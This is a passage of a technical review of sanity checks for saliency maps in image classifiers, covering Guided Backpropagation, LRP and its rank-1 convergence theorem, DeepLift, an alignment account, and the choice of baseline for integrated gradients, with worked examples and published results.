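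The input factor cannot be the only reason that maps from randomized networks still resemble the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that the bird's outline survives the entire cascade under gradient times input, as expected, but that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image and does not multiply by the input, also ends up as a noisy edge detector instead of plain noise. The appendix to *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* likewise reports that almost all the methods tried, including IG without the factor, gave recognizable pictures on untrained ResNets. It attributes this to the local connections of convolutional networks. Random filters evidently preserve much of an image, since in an experiment the appendix cites, AlexNet reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet with random convolutional layers and only the fully connected layers trained.

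### Tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

GBP has no input factor either, so none of this explains away its results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) defended it in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by objecting to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network should mark the digit, and a map for a random network may well mark it too. The two maps would then be alike even if the method were perfect. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, may have the same problem.

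They put this in the language of causal inference. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, so it confounds the comparison. The remedy is to compare over several tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network. The probability is of the task given the image. The original test is the special case with one natural task.

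Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks on which a random network could hardly stumble on the right answer:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. For a whole digit, this network's GBP map differed clearly from the random network's.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. For the same image, each network's map marked the object that decided its own label.
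- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from a group of five classes such as espresso and the other from a second group such as baboon. The label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet-18 that they fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy gave a GBP map of the espresso alone, while an untrained network and a pretrained one without fine-tuning gave maps of both halves.

The plain gradient passed the same tests, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in the sanity checks to prefer it to GBP. They suspected that the tests are too weak to distinguish between methods.

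They judged the maps by eye, from examples, but the differences in the two-object tasks are obvious enough to refute the claim that GBP maps are independent of the model. By then the corrected results had narrowed that claim to the higher layers. The two-object tasks provide little evidence about the narrower claim, because every comparison is between networks that differ from bottom to top. A network that must ignore baboons can learn to do so in its convolutional layers. GBP then omits the baboon because no active path leads back to it, which is the reason Nie and colleagues gave for missing backgrounds. The pretrained ResNet-18 is consistent with this explanation. It had learned both classes from ImageNet, yet its GBP map, like its plain gradient map, covered both pictures until fine-tuning changed the lower layers.

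The missing experiment would randomize only the last layer of the fine-tuned network and check whether the baboon reappears in the map. Alternatively, it could place an espresso and a banana, which belong to the same group, in one image and compare the maps for their two logits. In Nie and colleagues' partly trained VGG-16, the map hardly changed once the lower layers had their trained weights, which suggests that GBP would fail both tests.

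The formula has its own weakness. If $\Lambda(x)$ is not zero, the model affects the map on some task, but a user has one network and one task. If the trained and random networks give the same map on that task, the map can't help the user tell them apart, even if the method does well on other tasks, such as pictures of espresso and baboons. Yona and Greenfeld do establish that such a map may still be correct. The parameter test detects a lack of information about training, so a failure doesn't always mean the map is wrong.

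*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* shows a use for GBP's dependence on lower layers. The parameter test in its appendix, like Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, relied on comparing maps by eye, but the GBP maps did show that fine textures, such as an insect's wing or a dog's hair, had disappeared for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. A test without maps confirmed that this network and the ordinary ResNet-50 respond to different things. On a version of ImageNet that replaces the texture of objects and keeps their shape, the adversarially trained network got 11.08% of images right and the ordinary one 6.90%, although the ordinary one was better on normal images (75.84% against 71.52%).

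### Noise scores well

Unlike the critiques discussed so far, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) challenged the randomization procedure itself, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. In the first, they ranked regions of 1,000 ImageNet images by each method's scores, replaced the top 30 regions one after another with blurred copies, and recorded how far the class probability fell. On three different networks, GBP and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and IG, but under top-down randomization GBP did worse than those three methods.

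Part of their explanation concerns SSIM, one factor of which has the covariance of the two maps in its numerator. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and only a small constant is left there. A "method" that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect score. (Running it twice on the same network would expose it.)

Real maps mix structure and noise. Suppose a map consists of an outline that randomization leaves unchanged, plus noise that is different each time. If the outline has variance $s^2$ and the noise has variance $n^2$, the covariance factor is about $s^2/(s^2+n^2)$. When the noise has three times the variance of the outline, the factor is about 0.25, which looks like a drastic change even though the outline is the same. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot separate the effect of randomization from the amount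 of noise in a method, and that it favours methods whose maps are already noisy. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so quickly from point to point that they resemble noise.

The specks in a gradient map are the derivatives of that particular network, not random additions. A network with different weights has different derivatives, so the gradient passes the test because it depends on the weights. But a method with a lower SSIM is not necessarily a better explanation than one with a higher SSIM, although people had begun to use the test to rank methods this way.

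### What randomization leaves in place

The rest of the explanation is that the lower layers still limit which pixels can affect the output after the top of a network is randomized. Binder and colleagues write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the part that keeps its weights and $g$ is the part that loses them. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score before and after randomization. They randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16 and explained the outputs with LRP. Across five random draws, a lake and a lawn stayed dark in the maps, while the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers stayed visible.

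Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Take a neuron in the first randomized layer, with Gaussian weights of mean zero, and divide its inputs into large activations and small ones, where every large one is at least $K$ times every small one. When the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes more is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}}$$

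where the $n$ are the numbers of activations in each group. For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3%. So if the trained lower layers respond strongly to the fish, a random neuron above them will most likely still get most of its input from the fish. The guarantee weakens when the small activations are very numerous: with a hundred small ones for each large one, the bound rises to 25%. It also covers one neuron only, and Binder and colleagues rely on their pictures for the claim that whole networks behave the same way.

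Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. Randomizing a single convolutional layer in a ResNet-34 left the 1,000 logits correlated with their original values, because much of the signal had gone around the layer. If the output has hardly changed, a good explanation shouldn't change much either. This is a fair objection to randomizing one layer at a time, but a weaker one to cascading randomization, which starts with the output layer and so destroys the meaning of the logits at the first step.

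These arguments show that even a faithful method should produce somewhat similar maps after randomization, but they don't fully explain GBP's behavior. A random top layer will reverse the sign of many contributions even when their locations stay the same, and Binder and colleagues themselves say that the test misleads most when it compares absolute scores. GBP, however, discards negative signals. In the three-unit network used to compare the ReLU rules, which has no skip connections and responds to both pixels, the GBP map kept its proportions when new output weights changed the pixels' relative influence.

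GBP's success with blurred regions does not contradict its failure under randomization. GBP marks edges and texture, which blurring removes. Removing the main object's texture would lower the probability of most classes that fit the image, so a map can do well on this test by finding the object, whichever logit it is supposed to explain. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have been a useful control.

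Binder and colleagues accept the test's principle that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They advise using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström's 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, which Hedström and colleagues developed in their 2024 paper. They also list smaller faults in the original procedure. One is that it scaled each map by its lowest and highest values, so a single extreme pixel could change the contrast of all the others. Binder and colleagues had suggested instead dividing each map by the square root of its average squared score.

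The smooth version of the test reduces noise in the maps by averaging them. It adds slight random noise to $N$ copies of the image, computes a map for each, and averages the maps before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. If the noise in the maps is independent from copy to copy, averaging 50 maps divides the noise variance by 50. In the example with the unchanging outline, this would raise the SSIM factor from 0.25 to 0.94, making it clear that the outline had stayed.

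With $N=50$, the gradient-based methods scored worse on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, while the scores of GBP and a version of LRP hardly changed. This supports the suspicion that noise had inflated the gradient's scores. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank by only roughly a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes can't be the main reason the methods differ. Averaging gradients over noisy copies is also exactly what SmoothGrad does, so the score the smooth test gives the gradient is actually SmoothGrad's.

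The efficient version gives up comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into $B$ bins, takes the fraction $p_i$ in each, and computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the bins:

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i$$

The test measures the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map $e$ to a fully randomized network's map $\hat e$, $(\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e))/\xi(e)$. If 90% of the scores are in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the result is about 1.1. The idea is that a network that has learned nothing should have a less informative explanation.

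The efficient test detects the noise generator, whose entropy is the same for every network. But entropy doesn't depend on where the scores are. If randomization moved every bright pixel from the dog to the wall without changing the histogram, the result would be zero, as it would for an unchanged map. The test therefore measures something narrower than dependence on the weights.

Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten methods on four combinations of network and data, from small networks for digits and clothing to VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The ranking of the methods varied, and none came first throughout. Even with every layer randomized, no method reached the entropy of purely random scores, and Hedström and colleagues concluded that all the methods underperform in absolute terms. The comparison with random scores is a weak basis for such a harsh conclusion, because Binder and colleagues'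 argument about architecture gives a reason for a random convolutional network's map to keep some structure.

Both repairs also change the order of randomization. The smooth test's experiments randomize from the bottom layer up, and the efficient test compares only the trained network with the fully randomized one. This deliberately removes the trained features that survive a top-down cascade, but it also removes the evidence for the main criticism of GBP, that its maps do not depend on the higher layers. This can be seen only while the lower layers keep their trained weights. Once the first layer is random, a GBP map will change whether or not it depends on the higher layers. GBP can therefore pass a bottom-up test, which checks whether a map depends on the network at all, and still fail a top-down test, which checks whether it depends on the part that turns features into a decision.

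### Paths that change while the map does not

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes comparing the calculations that produce saliency maps rather than the maps themselves. It describes a backward pass as a game in which two players, one standing for positive influence and the other for negative, choose a route from the output down to the pixels. The players' strategies give every route a probability, and adding up the weighted routes that end at a pixel gives its score. With suitable rules, these scores equal the gradient or the scores of a common version of LRP. The map then summarizes the distribution over routes, which is a much larger object.

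Two distributions $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$ differ by their Hellinger distance,

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\,\Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

where ζ runs over all routes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no route in common. Suppose one pixel reaches the output through two hidden units. If one network sends 90% of the traffic through the first unit and another sends 90% through the second, the sum is 0.6 and $H$ is 0.63, but all the traffic still ends at the same pixel, and the map is the same.

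In a top-down cascade, $H$ jumped at the first randomized layer and stayed near its value for a fully random network, while the maps changed more gradually. On a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the LRP map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, ignoring signs, after every layer had been randomized. Across images, the distance between routes and the similarity between maps were almost unrelated, with correlations no larger than 0.19. The experiment covered the gradient and LRP, and did not measure route distances for GBP or IG. But something similar happens in Nie and colleagues' random network, where GBP maps for two classes run through different sets of positive weights and average out to the same picture.

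However, $H$ could be large even for two networks that behave identically. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged but moves every route through those units, so $H$ violates implementation invariance. Replacing the weights almost inevitably changes the routes, so the more useful finding is where the information is lost. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, the maps do fail under randomization, but the loss happens between the calculation and its projection onto the pixels, so no one can recover the information from the map alone.

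## Why related backpropagation rules also ignore later layers, 2019–2025

GBP belongs to a family of modified backpropagation methods, which send a score back through the network using a rule other than the true gradient. Adebayo and colleagues had found the problem only in GBP and its combination with Grad-CAM. Sixt and colleagues tested the rest of the family and found that several forms of LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD), Excitation Backprop, PatternAttribution, DeconvNet and RectGrad also failed. Only DeepLift passed. Other researchers had already used these methods, in one case applying a form of LRP to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

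Nie and colleagues explained GBP's behaviour with a theorem about Gaussian weights. The LRP-type rules fail for a different reason, which also applies to trained weights.

### Passing back only positive relevance

DTD, Excitation Backprop and the version of LRP called LRPα1β0 share the z+ rule. They start with the logit's value and divide it among the units of each layer in turn. A unit's share is its relevance. Let $h_j$ be the activation of unit $j$ in the lower layer, which is never negative after a ReLU, and let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from $j$ to unit $i$ in the layer above. If unit $i$ has relevance $R_i$, unit $j$ receives

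$$R_j=\sum_i \frac{[w_{ij}h_j]^+}{\sum_k [w_{ik}h_k]^+}\,R_i$$

where $[t]^+$ means max(0, t). Suppose three lower units contribute 6, 2 and −5 to a unit above, whose value is therefore 3. The rule ignores the −5 and gives the first unit 75% of the relevance and the second 25%. The third gets nothing, although without it the unit's value would have been 8.

For a given image, each layer's fractions in this formula form a matrix $Z$ with no negative entries. The map is the product of these matrices and the relevance vector at the top, $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n R_n$, with $Z_1$ closest to the pixels.

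### Products that approach rank 1

A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns are multiples of a single column $c$. It can then be written as $c\gamma^T$, where the entries of γ are the multiples, and for any vector $v$

$$c\gamma^T v = (\gamma\cdot v)\,c$$

The result always lies along $c$, and $v$ determines only its length and sign. If the product of the lower layers' matrices has rank 1, the layers above can only scale the map or reverse its sign, and a viewer can't see the scale.

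Products of non-negative matrices tend towards rank 1. Take the first two units of the earlier three-unit network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2)$, at the input (1,1). Both have the value 3. The first unit gets two thirds of its value from $x_1$ and one third from $x_2$, and the second unit the reverse, so the z+ matrix is one third of

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

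A next layer with the same weights receives (3,3) and divides it in the same proportions. Each further layer therefore multiplies by $A$ again, apart from the factor of one third, which doesn't affect directions.

| Layers | Map for the first top unit | Map for the second top unit | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ($A$) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 ($A^2$) | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
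| 3 ($A^3$) | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The cosine between two maps is 1 when they point in the same direction. With one layer, a viewer can tell which unit the map should explain, but with three layers the angle between the two maps is only about 4 degrees.

The columns of $A$ span a cone. Each column of $A^2$ is a sum of the columns of $A$ with positive coefficients, so it lies inside that cone. The columns of $A^3$ lie inside the cone spanned by the columns of $A^2$, and so on. Each layer therefore narrows the range of saliency maps that the layers above it can produce.

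### The conditions of the theorem

Sixt and colleagues proved that if an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, A_3,\dots$ approaches a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns, the product $A_1A_2A_3\cdots$ converges to a rank-1 matrix. Mathematicians already had similar results for square matrices.

Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no row has a positive entry in both, which means the two upper units draw on separate lower units. The identity matrix is the extreme case, and repeatedly multiplying it by itself produces no convergence. Dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit below, meet the conditions, but convolutions meet them only in part. A 1×1 convolution combines channels only within each location, so convergence happens separately at each one, and the layers above can still determine how much relevance each location gets.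 Overlapping filters mix locations, but more slowly than a dense layer does. In ResNet-50, the final convolutions work on a grid of only 7×7 locations, and several successive 3×3 filters were enough for considerable convergence across the whole grid.

A real network also has finitely many layers, so the theorem does not guarantee that its saliency map has lost all information from later layers. How much remains depends on how fast convergence happens. Sixt and colleagues found exponential convergence in simulations. The example also converges exponentially, with the gap between the cosine and 1 shrinking eight- or ninefold for each added layer.

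### Why the gradient escapes and GBP needs another proof

In the example, the gradient would give exactly the same maps as the z+ rule, because all the weights are positive and all the units are on. Trained networks have negative weights too, and then the two part company. Consider

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $B$ are at right angles, and so are the columns of every higher power of $B$, so a backward pass through any number of such layers keeps the two signals distinct. Replacing the −1 with 0 destroys this information by bringing the columns closer together. The cosine between them is 0.71 after one layer, 0.89 after two and 0.95 after three.

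Negative entries don't guarantee that the maps stay distinct, however. If both 1s in $A$ become −1s, the columns of its cube have a cosine of −0.997, so the two maps are nearly the same apart from their sign. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, so whether a trained network's gradient keeps its signals distinct has to be measured. The evidence so far suggests that it does, since Nie and colleagues found that gradient maps for two random logits in VGG-16 were far apart. The theorem also doesn't apply to IG, which adds up gradients along a line, or to LRPz, the form of LRP that keeps negative contributions and matches gradient times input.

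The theorem does not cover GBP because it requires non-negative matrices, and GBP multiplies by the network's actual weights, some of which are negative. GBP also applies a ReLU to the backward signal between layers. What the ReLU discards depends on the signal, so no single matrix turns every top-level signal into its map. Sixt and colleagues therefore describe GBP's problem as a different failure and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory. But Nie and colleagues' theorem covers only random networks, so neither theorem applies to GBP in trained networks.

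There is also no complete proof that PatternAttribution ignores later layers. The method builds on PatternNet, which replaces each weight vector in the backward pass with a "pattern", an estimate of the direction in which the unit's input carries signal instead of noise. PatternNet computes each pattern by multiplying the weight vector by the covariance matrix of the layer's input, which pulls every pattern towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. In VGG-16, almost every layer's pattern matrix stretched vectors more than six times as much along its main direction as along the next, so repeated multiplication soon leaves little besides the main direction. PatternAttribution instead uses the entry-by-entry product of patterns and weights, and Sixt and colleagues had only measurements for that product.

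### DeepLift and double negatives

A pixel can support a class by exciting a unit that raises the class's logit or by suppressing a unit that lowers it. Suppose a unit in an earlier layer connects with weight 3 to a unit with relevance 1, and with weight −2 to a unit with relevance −1. Its total support is 3·1 + (−2)·(−1) = 5. GBP sets the −1 to zero before multiplying by the weight of −2, which gives 3.

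DeepLift counts both. It keeps separate totals of positive and negative relevance, $R^+$ and $R^-$, and splits each layer's weights into a positive part $W_+$ and a negative part $W_-$. For units whose activation is above its baseline value, the positive total one layer down is

$$W_+^T R^+ + W_-^T R^-$$

Because of the second term, the double negative, negative relevance at one layer can become positive at the layer below, and positive relevance can become negative.

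Sixt and colleagues attributed DeepLift's success to this mixing and tested the explanation by removing the mixing. In their altered version, positive relevance passes only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The positive chain is then a product of non-negative matrices, and the negative chain becomes one too, because multiplying two non-positive matrices gives a non-negative matrix. The altered method converged, as expected from this structure.

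This is the strongest experiment in the paper because DeepLift and its altered version use the same network and activations. Activation size, which Binder and colleagues later blamed for some of the similarity between maps, therefore cannot explain why only the altered version converges. Passing this test does not show that DeepLift is sound in general, since it still violates implementation invariance, as Sundararajan and colleagues had shown.

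### Measuring the loss of information

Sixt and colleagues used the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10. All results came from 200 validation images.

They first used SSIM to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random logit. In one example, they used LRPα1β0 to explain VGG-16's logits for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. They rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and took the L1 norm of the difference, which adds up the absolute differences. It was 0.000371, and the two maps look identical to a viewer.

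In the second experiment, Sixt and colleagues randomized the layers in a cascade from the last to the first. Under DTD and LRPα1β0, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map without changing anything else, as the rank-1 formula allows. They therefore also compared the original map with the inverted new map and recorded the higher SSIM. Otherwise, merely swapping red and blue would have counted as a large change. Randomizing the last layer did not visibly change GBP's maps.

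Both experiments depend on SSIM, which can make noisy maps look sensitive to the weights. The third measure, cosine similarity convergence, avoids this by leaving the network unchanged. Sixt and colleagues picked a layer, replaced the relevance there with random numbers, and propagated it downward. They repeated this with a second set of random numbers and computed the cosine between the two results at each layer below. The cosines in the table for $A$ are this measure for the signals (1,0) and (0,1). A value near 1 means that what distinguished the two signals has been lost. They followed 1,000 of these backward passes, using five random vectors for each image.

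All the modified methods except DeepLift converged on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. LRPαβ can let a little negative relevance through, because it multiplies positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, where α − β = 1. At the most common setting, α = 2 and β = 1, its maps converged even though the theorem no longer applies. At α = 5, they still converged considerably on ResNet-50. Only larger values of α prevented convergence, and those maps were noisy.

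This suggests that clean maps and sensitivity to later layers are hard to combine. Kim and colleagues had found that, in plain gradient maps, the same repeated multiplication made small signals on irrelevant features grow exponentially during backpropagation and end up as background noise. RectGrad's threshold removes that noise, but the method failed Sixt and colleagues' tests even at the recommended setting.

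The theorem shows that the influence of later layers shrinks, and in convolutional layers the shrinkage is partly local. The abstract's phrase "independent of the parameters of later layers" is therefore too strong as a general statement, though it fairly describes what a viewer would see in the cat and spaniel maps.

### One explanation for both failures

By 2020, theorems had shown that GBP ignores later layers in random networks and that the z+ rule does so in long chains of layers. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, derive both failures from the fact that both methods remove negative terms, which aligns the map with the input. The paper still seems to be a preprint. The bibliography dblp listed it only as one in April 2025, as did CSAuthors' list of Zheng's publications in a copy from January 2026.

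For GBP, one can see the alignment directly. Let $h$ be the input to a layer without bias terms, and let $c_i$ be the signals that survive the backward ReLU. They are all positive and belong only to units that are on. The layer sends back $T=\sum_i c_i w_i$, and

$$h\cdot T=\sum_i c_i\,(w_i\cdot h) > 0$$

because a unit is on only if $w_i\cdot h$ is positive. The backward ReLU at the next layer down removes only entries that would have lowered this product, so the same inequality holds all the way to the pixels. It holds for trained and random weights and for every logit, as long as some signal survives. The gradient has no such property. In the three-unit network at (1,1), the logit with the value −3 has the gradient (1,−4), whose product with the input is −3. Its GBP map is (4,2), and the product is 6.

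The z+ rule gives the same result for a different reason. A unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by a factor that cannot be negative if the relevance in the layer above is positive. The relevance vector therefore also has a positive dot product with the layer's input.

This alignment also limits how much maps for different classes can differ. If two maps each have a cosine of $q$ with the input, the cosine between them is at least $2q^2-1$. The GBP maps (2,1) and (1,2) both have a cosine of 0.949 with the input (1,1), so the cosine between them must be at least 0.8, and it is exactly 0.8. But at $q=0.5$ the bound is −0.5, which barely restricts the maps. A positive dot product only guarantees an angle below 90 degrees, and two images 80 degrees apart can look nothing alike.

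A close match between map and input requires more assumptions about the weights. Zheng and colleagues' theory assumes that the weight vectors are isotropic (pointing in all directions equally), orthogonal (at right angles to each other) and equal in norm (length). Under isotropy, the parts of the active weights that don't point towards the input cancel out. Orthogonality and equal norms help preserve the match across several layers. If a layer meets these two conditions and has as many units as inputs, multiplying by its weights forward and then back restores the input up to scale, except for what the ReLUs remove.

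Trained networks need not meet these conditions, and isotropy fails in them because their filters cover only some directions, as Nie and colleagues had noted. Like Nie and colleagues' theorem, Zheng and colleagues' theory therefore guarantees much less than image recovery for the networks people want to explain, so the case for it has to come from experiments.

### Testing the rival explanations

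Three comparisons concern points on which the theories might differ. One replaces Gaussian weights with weights from a ring or a uniform distribution. The original theorem covers neither, but alignment should hardly depend on the choice. For the patch (3,4) and weight vectors of equal length in random directions, which form a ring, the average active weight points exactly along the patch. If each weight is instead uniform between −1 and 1, the average contribution is (0.125, 0.203), whose cosine with the patch is 0.996. A picture under all three distributions would therefore fit the alignment theory, but it would be weak evidence against Nie and colleagues' theory, because their proof uses the Gaussian assumption mostly for its symmetry and is easy to extend.

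Another test is to remove weights instead of randomizing them. This better separates the explanations, because a randomized layer still has many active units, which supply the positive terms that produce alignment. Removing weights takes those terms away. If alignment is why maps survive randomization, removal should damage them more, even though a random layer is just as useless for classification.

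The remaining comparison, between large and small activations, bears on Binder and colleagues' explanation. Although GBP uses only whether a unit is on, activation size still matters because the sum for $h\cdot T$ weights each surviving signal by the unit's activation, $w_i\cdot h$. With Gaussian weights and equal signals, the more active half of the responding units supplies about 80% of the alignment. Large activations therefore matter under both theories, so an effect of activation size cannot by itself decide between them.

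Zheng and colleagues conclude that their theory predicts behaviour that earlier theories do not cover. That seems fair as a claim about scope, since a single inequality applies to GBP, RectGrad and the z+ rule. It is less clear that the older explanations are wrong. The DeepLift experiment, for instance, still supports the rank-1 account as well as it did before 2025.

### Information the model uses

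Zheng and colleagues also claim that these maps "inherently reflect the key input information utilized in decision-making". This contradicts the view, which began with Nie and colleagues, that GBP maps are unrelated to the decision.

To support the claim, Zheng and colleagues use a measure called KIS, which feeds the map itself into the network as an image and compares the result with the original decision. On a model with 92.47% accuracy, the results formed two groups, one where the decision stayed consistent and one where it changed considerably. Decisions in the consistent group were more often correct. They then tried a more common approach, which keeps the real image and removes the pixels with below-average scores, but this predicted errors only weakly. Removing the pixels with small absolute scores worked better because it preserved strongly negative pixels, but it still did not work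 as well as feeding in the map. They attribute these weaker results to artifacts from blanking out parts of an image.

These results show that the maps contain enough of the image for the network to recognize many objects. That is weak evidence that the maps explain the network's decisions, because an exact copy of the photograph would do even better, producing the same classification every time. The link with accuracy also has a simpler explanation, since a photograph with one clear object is easier to classify and probably also easier to recognize after GBP or a similar method has distorted it. A better test would feed in the map for the wrong logit. If the network still classifies the map for "spaniel" as "cat", the map contains information about the cat whichever class it is meant to explain.

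Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by "decision". The experiments with partly trained networks had shown that a GBP map depends on which patterns get through the trained convolutional layers, but hardly on how the later layers weigh them. "Unrelated" is therefore wrong for trained networks, and "utilized" is too strong if it means more than that the patterns were available to the later layers.

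Experiments with backdoors come closer to testing whether the maps show information the network uses. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger in an image makes the network output the attacker's chosen class. Zheng and colleagues tried four attacks, each with a success rate above 99%, on 5,000 clean images and 5,000 with triggers. The maps highlighted the trigger. Since the trigger changes the decision, the network certainly uses it. But a method that copied the image would also show a visible trigger. Running the same triggered images through a network without the backdoor would show how much of the highlighting comes from training.

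Two of the four attacks fall into each KIS group. With BadNet, which adds a fixed pattern, and Dynamic, which varies the pattern's position, the network still predicted the attacker's class when given only the map. With InputAware, whose trigger is specific to each image, and WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, the prediction changed. Zheng and colleagues infer that some features determine a class by themselves, while others do so only in combination with the rest of the image. Most tests of saliency maps that use backdoors rely on BadNet or its variants, so they cover only the first kind of feature.

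## How the baseline and the path change integrated gradients, 2017–2026

Integrated gradients (IG) uses the network's true gradients, unlike the modified backpropagation methods, but its scores also depend on a baseline and a path that the network does not determine.

### Shifted inputs

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) showed that adding a constant to the inputs can change IG even when the model's outputs stay the same. For example, for $f(x)=3x$ at $x=2$, IG with a baseline of 0 gives 6. If we add 1 to every input and adjust the bias to keep the outputs the same, the input becomes 3 and the model becomes $g(z)=3z-3$, which still outputs 6. But IG with a baseline of 0 now gives 3 × 3 = 9. Both results satisfy completeness, because $f(2)-f(0)=6$ and $g(3)-g(0)=6-(-3)=9$.

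Kindermans and colleagues did the same in an experiment with MNIST digits. One network received pixel values from 0 to 1. A second received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so its values ran from −1 to 0. It had the same weights as the first, except for first-layer biases that cancelled the shift, so the two networks had the same outputs and gradients for every image. IG gave different maps for the two networks when the baseline was all zeros, but the same maps when the baseline was a black image, which is 0 for the first network and −1 for the second. They concluded that a saliency method is unreliable if it is affected by an input shift that does not affect the model.

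The natural reply is that the baseline is an input too, so it must be transformed along with the data. A baseline of 0 in the new units corresponds to −1 in the old ones, so IG compares the input with a different baseline. Moving the baseline to 1 restores the answer of 6. The same holds for any network. If $g(x+s)=f(x)$ for every $x$, the two functions have the same gradients at corresponding points, and IG for $g$ from $x'+s$ to $x+s$ equals IG for $f$ from $x'$ to $x$.

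This shows that the formula is not at fault, but using a zero baseline without checking what zero represents can still distort the map. Image software commonly subtracts an average colour before passing a picture to the network, so an array of zeros represents that colour, not black. The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, shifting the input by $s_i$ while leaving the baseline at zero adds $w_is_i$ to each score. Someone who controlled the preprocessing could therefore use a drawing as the shift and make traces of it appear in the map without changing any prediction.

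### Pixels that match the baseline

The factor $x_i-x'_i$ makes a pixel's attribution zero if the pixel has the same value in the input and the baseline, regardless of how the network uses it. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel in the input therefore gets an attribution of zero.

Suppose a model detects a dark spot at one pixel and outputs $F=1-x_1$, where $x_1$ is 0 for black and 1 for white. For a black pixel, the output is 1. A black baseline also gives an output of 1, so the pixel's integrated gradients score is 0. A white baseline gives an output of 0 and a score of (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, so only the white baseline shows that the model responds to darkness.

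Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) drew attention to this problem in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* and examined several alternatives to a black image. Each alternative can miss important pixels or has another drawback.

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Black image | Black pixels score zero |
| Blurred copy of the input | Smooth areas score close to zero, because blurring hardly changes them |
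| Random noise | Pixels that happen to match the noise score zero, and these differ with every draw |
| Image as far from the input as possible | Every pixel differs, but the baseline is a kind of negative of the input and so carries information about it |
| Average of the scores over many training images | Needs many runs, and the scores explain the difference from an average output |

Averaging over baselines may not remove a blind spot. In a linear model, a pixel's mean score over several baselines is its weight $w_i$ times the difference between its value and its average baseline value. With one black and one white baseline, that average is mid-grey, so mid-grey pixels score zero. In a deep network, the scores from the two baselines may not cancel exactly, but a pixel can still lose attribution this way. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

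Later measurements do not point to one either. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) compared three choices by how well IG's scores separated the pixels of an annotated region from the rest. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a random pixel inside the region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Images | Black | Black and white, averaged | Two random baselines, averaged | Edge detector |
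|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Inception) | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.610 |
| Open Images (ResNet) | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 | 0.606 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.643 |

Random baselines did best on ordinary photographs and worst on the retinal images, which came from a test of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. This may be because retinal photographs usually have a black surround with no medical content, and a black baseline correctly gives that area zero attribution. On Open Images, IG scored lower than an edge detector that ignores the network, whichever of the three baselines it used. However, AUC rewards maps that highlight the object, and the network may have used something else.

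### What a baseline asks

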